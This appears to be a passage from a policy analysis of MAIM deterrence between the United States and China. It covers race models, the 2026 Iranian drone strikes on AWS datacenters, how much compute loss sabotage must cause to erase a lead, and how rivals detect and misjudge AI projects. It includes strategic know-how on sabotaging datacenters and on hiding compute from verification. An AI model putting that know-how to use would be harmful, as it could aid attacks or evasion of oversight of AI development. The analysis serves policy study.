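Under the paper's formulas, if there is little doubt that the technology is possible, two evenly matched states in a winner-takes-all contest both race when losing control is less than about 1.6 times as bad as winning is good. Above about 8.9 times, each pauses regardless of what the other does. In between, they need to trust each other to pause. More doubt about whether superintelligence is achievable lowers both thresholds, to about 0.8 and 2.2 at the paper's moderate level of uncertainty.

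Disaster matters in the model by Roussel and colleagues but cancels out in Tan's because the players face different alternatives. In the Roussel model, a state that pauses can hope that its rival will pause too, in which case nobody runs the risk. Tan starts with the race already under way and assumes that the rival will accelerate. He draws the same contrast with a model by RAND researchers Lisa Abraham, Joshua Kavner and Alvin Moon, in which cooperation becomes stable once the harm from a misaligned AGI exceeds the advantage of moving first. Root (2026), also writing for RAND, similarly finds in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* that adding cumulative shared risks to a model of the race could create conditions for cooperation.

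Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman reached a similar conclusion earlier in *The Manhattan Trap*. Roussel and colleagues summarise the paper as describing the race as a trust dilemma, not a prisoner's dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, whereas in a trust dilemma, each would rather that both held back and races only because it fears that the other will. The dangers that make racing self-defeating in this argument include great-power conflict and loss of control. Of the three papers, *The Manhattan Trap* comes closest to MAIM, and Rendall and colleagues cite it on preventive war and strikes against datacenters.

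Sabotage could be useful in a trust dilemma even if it could not stop a determined racer. A state that wants to pause fears that a rival will cheat and pull ahead. If it could detect the cheating and wreck the rival's project, agreeing to pause and then pausing would both be less dangerous. Hendrycks and Khoja make this argument, saying that wary states would not accept a halt without some means of catching and stopping violators. In that role, the threat of sabotage enforces an agreement between states that already prefer restraint, so those states would have to reach an agreement first.

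## Technical evidence on how easily an AI project could be disabled

The builder in the example above had to estimate s, the chance that sabotage would stop its project. That chance depends largely on engineering factors, including where the chips sit, what powers them, who can enter the network, and how fast the owner can replace losses. It also depends on what the attacker wants, because a state can cripple a datacenter without stopping the programme that uses it.

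### Sites, security and supply

Hendrycks and Khoja argue in one paragraph that AI projects are easy to sabotage. Frontier development needs billions of dollars of hardware, in datacenters so large and hot that their owners cannot easily move them underground. Security at most laboratories is "remarkably lax", which leaves their information open to well-resourced states. Powerful states could also block the supply of the best AI hardware for months or years. Hendrycks and Khoja give most weight to the loss of competitiveness that would come from fixing these weaknesses soon.

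In the original paper, Hendrycks and colleagues write that nobody can currently defend an above-ground datacenter against hypersonic missiles, which fly at more than five times the speed of sound and can change course. A state could build underground instead, but construction would take three to five times as long as for a standard datacenter and cost several hundred billion dollars in total. Cooling the world's largest supercomputer underground would raise engineering problems that smaller underground sites do not have, and expanding it tenfold later would be prohibitively difficult. Rivals could sabotage the site during construction, and hackers or disloyal staff could still sabotage it afterwards.

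The estimated cost of burying datacenters, several hundred billion dollars, is now less of an obstacle than the estimated delay. Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026) puts the price of the first gigawatt of a planned five-gigawatt AI campus in the United Arab Emirates at $30 billion. At that rate the whole campus would cost about $150 billion. *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) reports that Amazon alone has committed $220 billion to capital spending in 2026, most of it for new infrastructure, so one company might now spend several hundred billion dollars in two years. But if an ordinary datacenter takes two years to build, burying it would add four to eight more, and a government that expects the race to end this decade cannot wait that long.

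The sites are big. Reuters describes the Emirati project as one of the largest outside the United States, and its original plan covered 26 square kilometres. But a site's value to a saboteur depends more on the share of one developer's usable chips it holds than on its size. Even a gigawatt campus is a poor target if it holds only a tenth of the developer's chips.

American capacity is growing in both the number and size of sites. Haranas reports that Amazon recently announced a third campus in Louisiana, bringing its commitments there to about $18 billion in 2026. According to AP's *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry’s vulnerability to physical disasters* (2026), Amazon groups its datacenters into 39 geographic regions but does not usually disclose how many datacenters it has. Even an outsider who can see every building from space may not know which ones a particular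 model depends on.

There is even less evidence on China. Neither Hendrycks and Khoja nor Abecassis, in his essay for MIRI, counts Chinese sites or estimates how much compute the largest one holds. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) cites a 2025 study by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, which found that public evidence on investment and the concentration of resources did not support the view that China was racing towards AGI. If that is still true, there may be no single Chinese project whose loss would matter as much as the loss of a leading American one. But China could have concentrated its resources without outsiders noticing.

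Laboratory security is the factor most likely to have changed since September 2025, because a company can tighten its network faster than it can relocate its buildings. But if Hendrycks is right that security strong enough to withstand a superpower takes many years to build, one year of improvement would still leave the laboratories vulnerable to the most capable states.

Weak security is also better evidence that a project could be spied on than that it could be sabotaged. A flaw in Slack would expose a laboratory's discussions, but to damage a project an intruder has to change something that matters and keep the change in place long enough to do harm. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum observe that even well-resourced states seem to find it difficult to do severe, targeted damage through cyberattacks, and that few such attacks have had a large effect, even in wars involving the states with the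 best hackers. War may be a poor guide, since a state that is already using missiles has less need for cyberattacks. Still, the record gives no reason to assume that an intruder who can get into a network can also wreck what runs on it.

Blocking the chip supply works more slowly than the other forms of sabotage. It leaves installed chips untouched, so a training run in progress would continue. The damage comes later, when the developer cannot add chips or replace those it has lost. A blockade would therefore do the most harm when combined with an attack on existing sites, because it would delay repairs.

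### The strikes on Amazon's datacenters in the Gulf

On 1 March 2026, after American and Israeli strikes on Iran, Iranian drones hit facilities belonging to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing arm. The Uptime Institute, which studies datacenter reliability, called it the first confirmed military attack on a hyperscale cloud provider (a company that rents out computing on the largest scale), according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*.

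Amazon first reported that unspecified "objects" had struck a datacenter in the UAE at about 4:30 a.m. Pacific time, late afternoon there, and started a fire. The fire department cut power to the building and its generators while it fought the blaze, according to Amazon's wording as reproduced in 404 Media's *Amazon Data Centers on Fire After Iranian Missile Strikes on Dubai*. Late on Monday Amazon confirmed that drones had directly struck two datacenters in the UAE and that another drone had landed near a datacenter in Bahrain and damaged it. Amazon reported structural damage, disrupted power and, in some places, water damage from firefighting, according to AP.

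Amazon builds its cloud to survive accidents by having other datacenters take over when some fail. Each region has at least three availability zones, clusters of datacenters with separate power and cooling, all within 100 kilometres of one another. The attack knocked out two of the three zones in the UAE and one in Bahrain. Tom's Hardware lists disruptions at Emirates NBD, First Abu Dhabi Bank, Abu Dhabi Commercial Bank, the ride-hailing and delivery company Careem, and the data company Snowflake. But AP judged the disruption localised and limited compared with earlier AWS software failures, which had caused outages around the world.

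Recovery has been slow. By 3 March Amazon was warning that recovery would be "prolonged", in a notice quoted in Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026). The National's *AWS Bahrain operations disrupted for second time this month* (2026) reports that drone activity disrupted the Bahrain region again on 23 March. In April Bahrain lost a second zone, and the whole region became unavailable.

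On 15 September, six and a half months after the first strike, Amazon announced that it could not restore access to its Bahrain region or to one of its three zones in the UAE. The damage had "exceeded what our regional and multi-AZ services are designed to withstand", according to the status update quoted in Reuters' *Amazon’s AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers*. *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (Markovic, 2026) reports that customer data in both countries was permanently lost. Amazon is replacing equipment in the UAE and has promised its next update on Bahrain in early 2027.

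In July, Iran's Revolutionary Guard also claimed a heavier strike, saying it had hit Amazon's central data infrastructure in Bahrain. TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026) reports the claim that cruise missiles destroyed it. Reuters' account of Amazon's September update attributes the region's loss to the disruptions in March and April and does not mention a July strike, so the claim is best not counted as evidence.

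The episode supports Hendrycks's claim about the buildings. Drones, which are far less formidable than hypersonic missiles, put datacenters out of use for more than half a year, and Amazon's redundancy failed once the damage reached more than one zone. A company can calculate how often pumps and transformers break, but it can't do the same for attacks by an enemy who chooses which zones to hit.

The strikes did much less harm to Amazon's customers than to its buildings. After the first strike, Amazon began advising customers to leave, and most moved their work out of Bahrain before the region went down in April. Haranas quotes the company as saying that most customers had restored their operations in other regions from backups or from data they could still reach.

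An AI developer could also copy a half-trained model to another region, but it would need enough free chips there to continue training. A bank's software can run on a little spare capacity in someone else's datacenter, whereas a frontier training run can occupy all of a developer's chips. Justin Copie, who runs the cloud company Innovative Solutions, told Haranas that people do not realise how scarce computing capacity is. An attack would therefore probably disrupt a training run more than the Gulf case suggests. Repairs may be faster in a country at peace, since Amazon was working in a war zone and said that it was putting its staff's safety first.

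The case has other limits as a test of MAIM. The targets were ordinary cloud facilities, and the strike had nothing to do with a bid for superintelligence. The Revolutionary Guard said it chose the Bahrain site because AWS hosted American military work there, a claim on which Amazon declined to comment. Iran's drones had to cross only the Gulf, and because Iran was already at war, fear of retaliation restrained it much less than it would restrain Beijing or Washington.

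The closest thing to a threat to sabotage an AI project came in April, when Iran's armed forces released a video naming Stargate UAE as a potential target. Stargate UAE is the first phase of an AI campus in the UAE, a partnership between G42 and American firms including OpenAI, Oracle and Nvidia. The video showed a map of the supposed site, and two people told Reuters that the location, near an air base that hosts American troops, was correct and had not been public.

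The Emiratis responded by changing the design. Four of Reuters' six sources said the campus would probably become a network of datacenters spread across the country. Officials are considering building some of it underground and putting the most sensitive data, such as the military's, in mountain sites. The plans also include interceptors for drones and missiles, and probably blast-resistant concrete and backup power and cooling. The first gigawatt is expected to go ahead with modifications. G42 says work is progressing as planned, and Reuters could not establish how the changes would affect the cost or schedule.

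A threat from a regional power at war is weak evidence of how the United States would respond to a threat from China. Even so, this builder began reviewing its plans soon after the first missile launches, and it chose dispersal over burial. Spreading the same chips across more sites is easier to start than digging, but a developer must then train one model across distant sites or accept smaller runs at each.

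### Delaying a project and stopping it

Abecassis doubts that sabotage can stop a project, partly because developers watch a model's performance closely during training. He expects them to notice interference well before the run ends and go back to a saved state. Attacks that destroy hardware have to reach a great many machines, which may differ in design and belong to different organisations, and a defender who notices the attack can switch off the power. He thinks it would also be hard to hit enough of the hardware with conventional weapons.

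Hendrycks and colleagues reply in effect that a developer may never notice. The results of training runs vary and are hard to predict even without interference, so sabotage can pass for bad luck. This is plausible when the damage is small. But engineers would investigate a large loss of performance, and a saboteur who keeps the damage small enough to go unnoticed gives up much of the effect.

Destroying part of a developer's compute may not be enough to erase its lead. Suppose that a training run needs three months on all of a developer's compute, and that the developer is four months ahead of its rival. If an attacker destroys a share f of the compute before the run starts, and nobody rebuilds or replaces any of it, the run takes 3/(1 − f) months. Losing 25 per cent of the compute extends the run from three months to four, which cuts the developer's lead to three months.

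To erase the lead, the attacker has to stretch the run to seven months, which means disabling four-sevenths of the developer's compute, or about 57 per cent. The delay grows faster than the share of compute lost. Losing half the compute delays the run by three months, and losing three-quarters delays it by nine. If the developer has four equal sites, disabling two leaves it one month ahead, so the attacker must disable three.

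The saved states protect finished work, so if the same 57 per cent loss comes halfway through the run, only six weeks of work remain and the delay is two months. Undetected tampering causes a somewhat longer delay. But even if a saboteur ruins the run on the first day and the developer discovers it only on the last, the delay is three months, a month less than the lead, provided the developer can start again at once.

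Spare capacity makes sabotage harder still. Many developers use part of their compute to serve customers and could switch it to training in an emergency. If the run needs only half of the developer's compute, losing half would not delay it, and a saboteur would have to disable 79 per cent of the total to erase the four-month lead.

The four-month lead is an assumption, and the current gap between the United States and China is hard to estimate reliably. Wildeford and Delaney estimated about six months in early 2025, and in September 2025 Hendrycks and Khoja did not dispute that the gap was a matter of months. Both statements are too old to measure the gap in October 2026. Developers also delay releasing new models, so a comparison of released systems can miss part of the gap. A range of two to nine months is safer than a single number, and where the gap falls in that range makes a considerable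 difference to the saboteur.

| Lead over the rival | Loss needed before the run starts | Loss needed halfway through | Loss needed before the start if the run uses only half the compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 40% | 57% | 70% |
| 4 months | 57% | 73% | 79% |
| 6 months | 67% | 80% | 83% |
| 9 months | 75% | 86% | 88% |

The calculation is pessimistic for the developer in one way, because it assumes that lost compute is never restored. If the developer restored all of it after two months, a 57 per cent loss at the start would set the project back about five weeks. The assumption is close to right for missile damage, since parts of Amazon's Gulf network were still out of service after six months. It does not fit a cyberattack that forces a site to shut down for a week.

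Abecassis says that Stuxnet, the malicious software that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, was a successful attack but probably affected only 11 per cent of the centrifuges it could have. If a cyberattack destroyed 11 per cent of the chips in the example, the run would finish about eleven days late. It would take eight such attacks before the run began, each destroying 11 per cent of the remaining chips, to use up a four-month lead.

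The 11 per cent figure comes from one old operation, so it cannot establish the figure for an attack on an AI project, and the comparison could mislead in either direction. A fault in a few chips can hold up a training run on thousands, so the share of hardware destroyed may understate the disruption. But engineers who run clusters of that size deal with failing chips all the time, so the disruption may also be smaller than that share suggests. The figure is best read as a warning that a sophisticated attack can work as intended and still leave most of the target running.

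An attacker has more to disable when the target country has other developers close behind the leader. Suppose the second-best American laboratory is two months behind the best. Disabling the leader would leave the United States two months ahead of China, and to remove that lead the attacker would also have to disable 40 per cent of the second laboratory's compute. Other developers provide less protection if the leader is running a recursion in secret, because a competitor that had not started its own would be a poor substitute.

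The arithmetic qualifies Abecassis's point that delay is a weak deterrent. The leader wants to be the only one with the technology, so a delay longer than its lead defeats that aim even if the project survives. If its lead is one month, losing a quarter of its compute is enough to cause such a delay.

That only works for an attacker that is also trying to build superintelligence. A government that wants nobody to build it gains only time from a delay. Hendrycks and Khoja do want time, since they hope MAIM will hold off destabilizing projects for some years while states work out something more stable. But a single attack in the example delays the project by months. To delay it by years, a saboteur would have to attack repeatedly, against a victim that knows it is a target.

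Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect big datacenters to eventually become unnecessary for progress beyond today's frontier, because algorithms and chips keep improving whatever happens to particular datacenters, and developers are learning to train models on scattered hardware. They therefore think deterrence could slow AI for a while but could not halt it permanently.

### If better cyber defence leaves only missiles

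Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum oppose racing to AGI and think carefully designed deterrence deserves further study. They worry about what happens if the lower steps of the escalation ladder stop working. A project that a government considers vital will get better protection, possibly with state backing. Its developer could use large numbers of AIs to find and fix flaws in its software, and AI-assisted monitoring could make covert tampering harder.

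If hacking and covert sabotage both became infeasible, a rival that still wanted to stop the project would have to threaten it with missiles. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum call this "a dangerously unstable situation". They imagine a state that wrongly believes its opponent is training its most advanced system in a particular datacenter, perhaps because the opponent has begun to hide its work. To keep its threat believable, the state might fire on the datacenter and risk a nuclear war. One frightened state without good enough hackers would be sufficient to create this problem, even if other rivals kept their cyber options.

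A developer on the verge of an intelligence recursion, which Hendrycks proposes as a red line, would have more AI labour for defending itself than anyone else. Covert sabotage might therefore fail just when rivals most needed it to work.

AI will help attackers too, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum leave open which side will gain more. They also slightly overstate their case in saying that deterrence would depend "solely" on missiles. Better software at a laboratory doesn't protect a power station that someone else owns, and a cyberattack on that station would still stop short of missiles. But such an attack is openly hostile and may cut off power to civilians, and a datacenter with its own generators could keep running through a short outage.

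Missiles may be the only dependable way to erase a lead even before cyber defences improve, if a cyberattack of Stuxnet's reach delays a developer by days or weeks and closing the gap with a rival takes months. Hendrycks's view that missile strikes are probably unnecessary is easier to accept if the aim is to signal alarm or spoil one training run than if it is to stop a country from reaching advanced AI first. The more a threat depends on missiles, the more its target may doubt that anyone will carry it out.

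### Whether both sides are equally exposed

This evidence does not suggest that the United States and China are equally vulnerable. American projects are easier to read about and, in Hendrycks's view, easier to spy on. American companies are also building some of their capacity abroad, where, as Iran has now shown, it is within range of states that could not strike Texas or Virginia.

Datacenters inside the United States or deep inside China are much harder to reach with conventional weapons. A missile aimed at one would have to cross an ocean or a heavily defended frontier, and the country under attack could not be sure before impact that it carried no nuclear warhead. Hacking and insiders are therefore more usable for the two main powers, but their effects are the least certain.

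China would probably find it harder than the United States to recover from a successful attack. American export controls restrict its access to the most advanced chips, so a Chinese developer that lost a large cluster could struggle to replace it. If one American company failed, several others could carry on. These differences partly offset China's advantage in knowing where to strike. Sabotage cannot disable a model whose weights are already public, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that many frontier models have public weights.

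The United States and China would also gain different things from sabotage. In the example, a Chinese attack that destroyed a quarter of the American leader's compute would shorten the lead from four months to three. An American attack that delayed a Chinese developer by a month would lengthen the lead to five months, but the Chinese project was not about to give China a monopoly. While the United States is ahead, it has less reason to carry out the kind of attack that MAIM predicts, no matter how vulnerable the Chinese sites are.

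## What a rival can observe of an AI project

A state cannot sabotage a project it has not found. In the example of States A and B, the builder raced unless there was at least an 83 per cent chance that its rival would both detect the project in time and act. To detect a bid for dominance, a rival has to learn where the computers are, what they are running, how capable the resulting system is and what the owner intends. The evidence is much better on some of these questions than on others.

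| What the rival must learn | Main evidence | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| Where the computing is | Satellite images, permits, power supply | Good for large sites, poor for small or disguised ones |
| What it is running | Leaks, hacking, insiders | Poor without a source inside |
| How capable the result is | Released models, test scores, company statements | Good after release, poor before it |
| What the owner intends | Public statements, intercepted messages | Poor |

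### Finding the computing

Outsiders can find large datacenters using only public material. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, runs a database of them. When Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* announced the database in November 2025, it covered 13 of the largest American sites. By September 2026 it covered 86 sites with an estimated 44 per cent of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, and it now lists 99. The analysts learn of a site from news, images or earlier research, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology*. They then study commercial satellite photographs, permits and company disclosures, and use models to estimate the site's power, chips and cost.

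The approach also works in China. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* follows a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia from October 2023, when land clearing began. In June 2025 the analysts judged the first building operational, partly because coloured smears on the image suggested that its cooling-tower fans were turning. In March 2026 another building had its cooling towers, but no vapour rose from them and a crane still stood over the roof, so the analysts did not count it as fully running. By May its fans were turning and cars were parked outside. In August they put the campus at 170 megawatts (MW) and about 81,000 H100-equivalents, a unit that expresses the computing power of any mix of AI chips as a number of Nvidia H100s. Intelligence agencies, with better satellites and other sources, presumably know at least as much.

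Satellite images can also show that a company's announcements are wrong. *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, published by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), compares company statements with photographs of sites in the United Arab Emirates and Tennessee and finds inconsistencies at both. But the researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued in 2024 that images reveal little about how many chips a site holds, what type they are or how much power they draw. FAS accepts that satellite images cannot show indoor hardware, and claims only that they can confirm construction and support broad estimates of capacity.

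Satellites can reliably detect datacenters above about 10 MW, or roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents, according to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a study of how governments could enforce AI agreements. Smaller sites are much harder to find. A 10 MW site needs cooling equipment that looks out of place on a small building, but a 1 MW site needs only the kind of chillers that hospitals and hotels have on their roofs, and a 100 kW site fits in a 12-metre shipping container. The 10 MW figure comes from a single open study, in which an automated classifier found every datacenter above that size and missed all four below it. Koopmanschap and Barten note that intelligence agencies may do better.

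Owners can also hide a site on purpose. Koopmanschap and Barten say nobody can fully rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think the upper end would be hard to hide. Epoch traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect further work to trace most of the rest, which would leave about a million chips unaccounted for. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) concludes that an ordinary industrial building would be a better hiding place than the seabed, because equipment can arrive in normal shipments and staff can come and go unnoticed.

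An AI project can be hard to detect from its power use. A continuous load of 10 MW resembles that of a cryptocurrency mine, smelter or paper mill, and a foreign government would need the utility's records to see it. A site with 100,000 H100s would draw about 130 MW. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), covert generation on that scale may be possible, since the reactors on some aircraft carriers produce up to the low hundreds of megawatts.

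Hendrycks and colleagues wrote that satellites can easily detect undeclared datacenters. That fairly describes the sites where companies now train their best models. Horinger has only about 7 per cent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI datacenter, and a hidden site of 10,000 H100-equivalents would have about an eighth of Horinger's. A state would struggle to hide a frontier training run at a site that small, at least until better algorithms reduce the computing a dangerous system needs. The evidence on location therefore favours the default claim.

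### What the computers are doing, and for whom

The same satellite photographs show almost nothing about how a datacenter is used. Epoch AI defines an AI datacenter as a place that companies may use to experiment on, train or deploy models, and does not try to tell these uses apart. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha*, the page for a Google site in Nebraska, lists Google DeepMind as the user but marks the entry "speculative".

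The red line that Hendrycks proposes, an intelligence recursion, concerns how computers are used. Thousands of AI systems doing research would run on the same chips as thousands answering customers, and would probably give off much the same heat, so a rival would need information from inside the project to tell them apart. Owners could provide logs, or install chips that prove cryptographically how they have been used (Daley 2026, *Proving the Negative*), but both require the owner's cooperation.

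American knowledge of Chinese computing seems to be thin, at least in public. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that Washington cannot know how China uses its chips without more information, which it could get by, for instance, making cloud companies identify their customers. The article expresses hope that the government secretly has a credible estimate. Even public claims can be hard to check. Meituan, a Chinese company, said it had trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips, and Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* considers whether this was technically plausible.

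A model's capability is easy to judge once it is released, because anyone can test it. Before release, a rival depends on what the developer publishes, and in 2026 developers have kept capable models in-house for months. Developers also publish their own measures of how much of their AI research is automated. Foreign analysts cannot check these figures, and companies have reasons to inflate them for investors and to understate them to regulators and rivals.

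Independent tests are becoming less useful too, because models now pass nearly every task on some of them. A score that high gives only a lower limit on a model's ability, so a government comparing two models with such scores could miss a large gap between them.

A project's intentions are the hardest thing for a rival to establish. The large American laboratories openly say that they want to build AGI or superintelligence, and the leading Chinese laboratories talk of national leadership in AI by 2030. Either statement could come from a company that wants to sell a product or a state that wants to dominate its rivals. The Washington Times (2025) reports that the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a panel that advises Congress, made a "Manhattan Project-like program" for AGI its top recommendation in 2024. An analyst in Beijing who didn't know how Washington works could mistake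 this advice for a declared bid for dominance. According to the same article, American policymakers are slowly acknowledging that they know too little about what happens inside private laboratories around the world.

### Arnold's case that observation is the weak point

Jason Ross Arnold made the fullest argument about these difficulties in August 2025, in AI Frontiers, a magazine that Hendrycks edits. He accepts that a monopoly on superintelligence would be dangerous and that great powers will therefore watch one another's progress closely, but he doubts that they will see enough to judge when to intervene.

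American analysts could make two kinds of mistake. If they saw China stockpiling advanced chips, they might infer that it was racing to build superintelligence when it was preparing a national cloud-computing service. Sabotage would then needlessly provoke retaliation. Analysts might also miss a powerful new model design, and the United States would fail to act. Arnold gives four reasons to expect such mistakes.

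Governments may watch the wrong things. Chips, computing power and datacenters are the easiest to track, but new algorithms, model designs and more efficient use of data can matter as much. Arnold's example is DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose R1 model shocked markets in January 2025 because it had cost far less than its American equivalents. He quotes an article in *The Cipher Brief* reporting that senior officials in both the Biden and Trump administrations said they were surprised. He infers from this that intelligence agencies had given little warning, which is reasonable but not certain, since officials can be surprised by things their analysts have told them. R1 was not a bid for dominance, but it does show that a chip count can understate what a laboratory can do.

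Arnold thinks a laboratory might make a breakthrough and use it before rivals clearly understand what is happening. Each side knows this, so a government that sees worrying but ambiguous signs has to choose between waiting for better information and attacking at once. Each side may also expect the other to attack if it thinks superintelligence is close, and so try to attack first.

Work on superintelligence is spread across many places. Arnold counts at least a dozen American laboratories at the frontier, some with several sites, and others in allied countries, such as Mistral in France. He thinks China can monitor its rival more easily, because American security is lax and open societies are easier to spy on. Chinese firms, by contrast, have close ties to a government that can watch its own citizens with few restrictions. Chinese companies release many of their models openly, though, which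 gives American analysts something to study. The number of laboratories is probably the least serious of the problems Arnold raises, since only a few could afford a bid for dominance and a spy agency can concentrate on those.

Spying can itself cause escalation. A spy who can find out how close a rival is to superintelligence can usually steal the methods as well, and the victim cannot tell which the spy intended to do. States also have a motive to spread false information that makes their progress look slow. During the Cold War the superpowers tolerated some espionage by each other, and Arnold considers it an open question whether the United States and China would do the same.

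His argument does not prove that observation will fail. Most of it concerns what could go wrong, and DeepSeek is the only case he offers. It is strongest on the choice of what to watch, because ordinary commercial growth also produces the buildings and chips that a rival can observe.

### Progress without a trigger

Arnold fears a sudden jump. Abecassis describes nearly the opposite problem, salami slicing, in which progress comes in small steps and none looks like the start of something bigger. Gradual progress gives spies more time but no distinct event to report, such as a nuclear test. An intelligence agency tracking automated research would have to decide how much automation should count as a warning, and any threshold it chose would be partly arbitrary.

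Abecassis points out that developers themselves could not predict how good their next model would be at finding software vulnerabilities. A foreign government has to make the same judgement from intercepted conversations among people who do not know the answer either. Even a spy who steals the complete plan of a training run won't know whether it will produce a dangerous model.

### Spies, insiders and a recursion that takes months

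A state could also learn what satellite photographs cannot show by placing an agent inside a laboratory or hacking its messages, and the record suggests that such access is feasible.

In 2024 the US Justice Department charged Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, with stealing confidential files about the chips and software in the company's AI datacenters while he was secretly working with Chinese companies. A jury convicted him in January 2026. *The New York Times* reported in 2024 that a hacker had broken into OpenAI's internal messaging system in 2023 and taken details of staff discussions about the company's technology, but had not reached the systems where it builds its models.

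*America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) is a wider assessment, based on a year of research into how the United States might secure a national project and on interviews with more than 100 specialists, including special forces operators and intelligence professionals. It warns that attackers could steal or monitor the models in today's top datacenters, according to TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*. The researchers also told TIME that sites still under construction, including OpenAI's Stargate, were probably open to the same attacks. An entry in the OECD's database of AI incidents, *US AI Datacenters Face Chinese Espionage and Sabotage Risks* (2025), says the report also documents past attacks that stole intellectual property in AI models.

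Information also leaks from Chinese companies. In a transcript that leaked in 2026, DeepSeek's head, Liang, discussed the company's computing infrastructure, how it trains and deploys models, and Huawei's AI systems. Tech Buzz China considered the leak important because Liang was so specific.

These cases are good evidence that outsiders can obtain secrets from AI companies, but some secrets are more useful to a would-be saboteur than others. Ding's files would have helped a competitor build a datacenter, but Beijing could not have learned from them whether Google was about to automate its research. Staff messages of the kind the OpenAI hacker read are much more likely to reveal such a change, since people inside a laboratory would discuss it. Hendrycks's point about a flaw in Slack is therefore one of the stronger parts of his case, though it applies mainly to Chinese observation of American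 laboratories.

Spies would also have time to work if Hendrycks is right that a recursion would take months and be noticeable. Hendrycks and Khoja write that most projections have a recursion taking months to years to reach superintelligence. Nobody has observed a recursion, so projections are the only evidence of how long one would take.

The longer a recursion runs, the more likely a rival is to discover it. Suppose that spies have a 30 per cent chance of discovering it each month. They would need about five months to reach the 83 per cent chance that would make State A hold back. But research would move faster than usual during those months. Hendrycks and colleagues give the example of a tenfold speed-up, which compresses a decade of progress into a year. At that speed, five months of recursion would yield about four years of ordinary progress, and the rival would still have to carry out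 the sabotage.

The monthly chance of detection is a guess, and a good source inside the laboratory could make it far higher. Rivals might also notice preparations before recursive self-improvement began. A process lasting months is reassuring only if rivals detect it near the start.

### Whether poor visibility is MAIM's problem

Hendrycks and Khoja answer Arnold by name, with the same reply that they give on premature attacks: poor visibility is a danger of any race to superintelligence, with or without MAIM. Arnold might not object, since he wants MAIM improved and calls it a necessary starting point. But the reply does nothing for the claim that MAIM already holds. That claim says rivals can now see a bid for dominance in time to stop it, and that builders know this. If rivals would see just as badly in a world without MAIM, they still see badly. The reply treats visibility as something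 that states will achieve by adopting MAIM's proposals, so it cannot also be the reason why MAIM works before they adopt them. (The idea that threats could extract the missing inspections runs into the circularity that Abecassis identified.)

A better defence of the default claim is that poor visibility may strengthen deterrence. Hendrycks and colleagues write that a state can expect sabotage if *any* rival believes its project poses an unacceptable risk. That belief need not be correct, so a builder with nervous, half-informed rivals might have more to fear than one whose rivals see clearly. Whether poor visibility does strengthen deterrence depends on how often the rivals are wrong.

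### False alarms

Suppose an intelligence agency watches 100 suspicious build-ups of computing power abroad, of which 10 are real bids for dominance. Its methods catch 80 per cent of the real bids and wrongly flag 20 per cent of the rest. These numbers are invented and probably overstate how well an agency could do.

| | Real bids | Ordinary build-ups | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 8 | 18 | 26 |
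| No alarm | 2 | 72 | 74 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

Of the 26 alarms, 8 are real, or about 31 per cent. The agency judges about four-fifths of cases correctly, but most of its alarms are false because ordinary build-ups are so much more common.

A cautious government will therefore hesitate to act on an alarm. In the example of States A and B, B lost 20 by attacking and gained 30 if the project was real. If the project has only a 31 per cent chance of being real, the expected gain falls to about 9, less than the loss, and B does better to leave it alone. B would need to be at least two-thirds sure. For an alarm to make B that sure, with the same number of real bids, the agency would have to cut its false-alarm rate from 20 per cent to about 4 per cent. A builder that understands this can discount the threat even though its rival has the means to attack and would do so if it were certain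 the project was real.

A government that is frightened enough will attack despite the risk of false alarms. If B's loss from a rival's superintelligence were above about 217, rather than the 100 in the example, B would have reason to attack after every alarm. It would then launch 26 attacks, 18 of them against projects that threatened nobody, and would still miss two real bids.

This also weakens deterrence, because a state that holds back still has a 20 per cent chance of being attacked. That is an expected loss of 6, counting only the 30 that an attack did to A beyond the loss of the project. A will now give up racing only if it expects a result worse than −6, so the chance of detection and attack needed to stop it rises from 83 per cent to 93 per cent. Deterrence depends on how much more often rivals attack real bids than ordinary projects, and poor visibility shrinks that difference.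 In the extreme case, where they attack both equally often, the threat gives a builder no reason to choose one over the other.

The proportion of suspicious build-ups that are real bids matters as much as the quality of the detector. If a third were real, the same agency's alarms would be right two-thirds of the time, just enough for B to act. If hardly any were real, almost all its alarms would be false. If the agency ran the same test on 600 large datacenters, with one real bid among them, it would raise about 120 false alarms. It would probably begin with the few sites big enough to matter, which is a good reason to think that the evidence on location helps.

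Governments have argued before over how much uncertainty of this kind to accept. Daley recalls the negotiations of 1963 on a complete ban on nuclear tests, when seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake. Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year and Washington asked for seven. Both numbers reflected political judgements about how much doubt a government could accept, not scientific findings, and the treaty signed later that year did not ban underground tests. The problem is harder with AI, because an earthquake and a bomb are different events, whereas a commercial training run and the opening stage of a bid for dominance may be the same run on the same chips.

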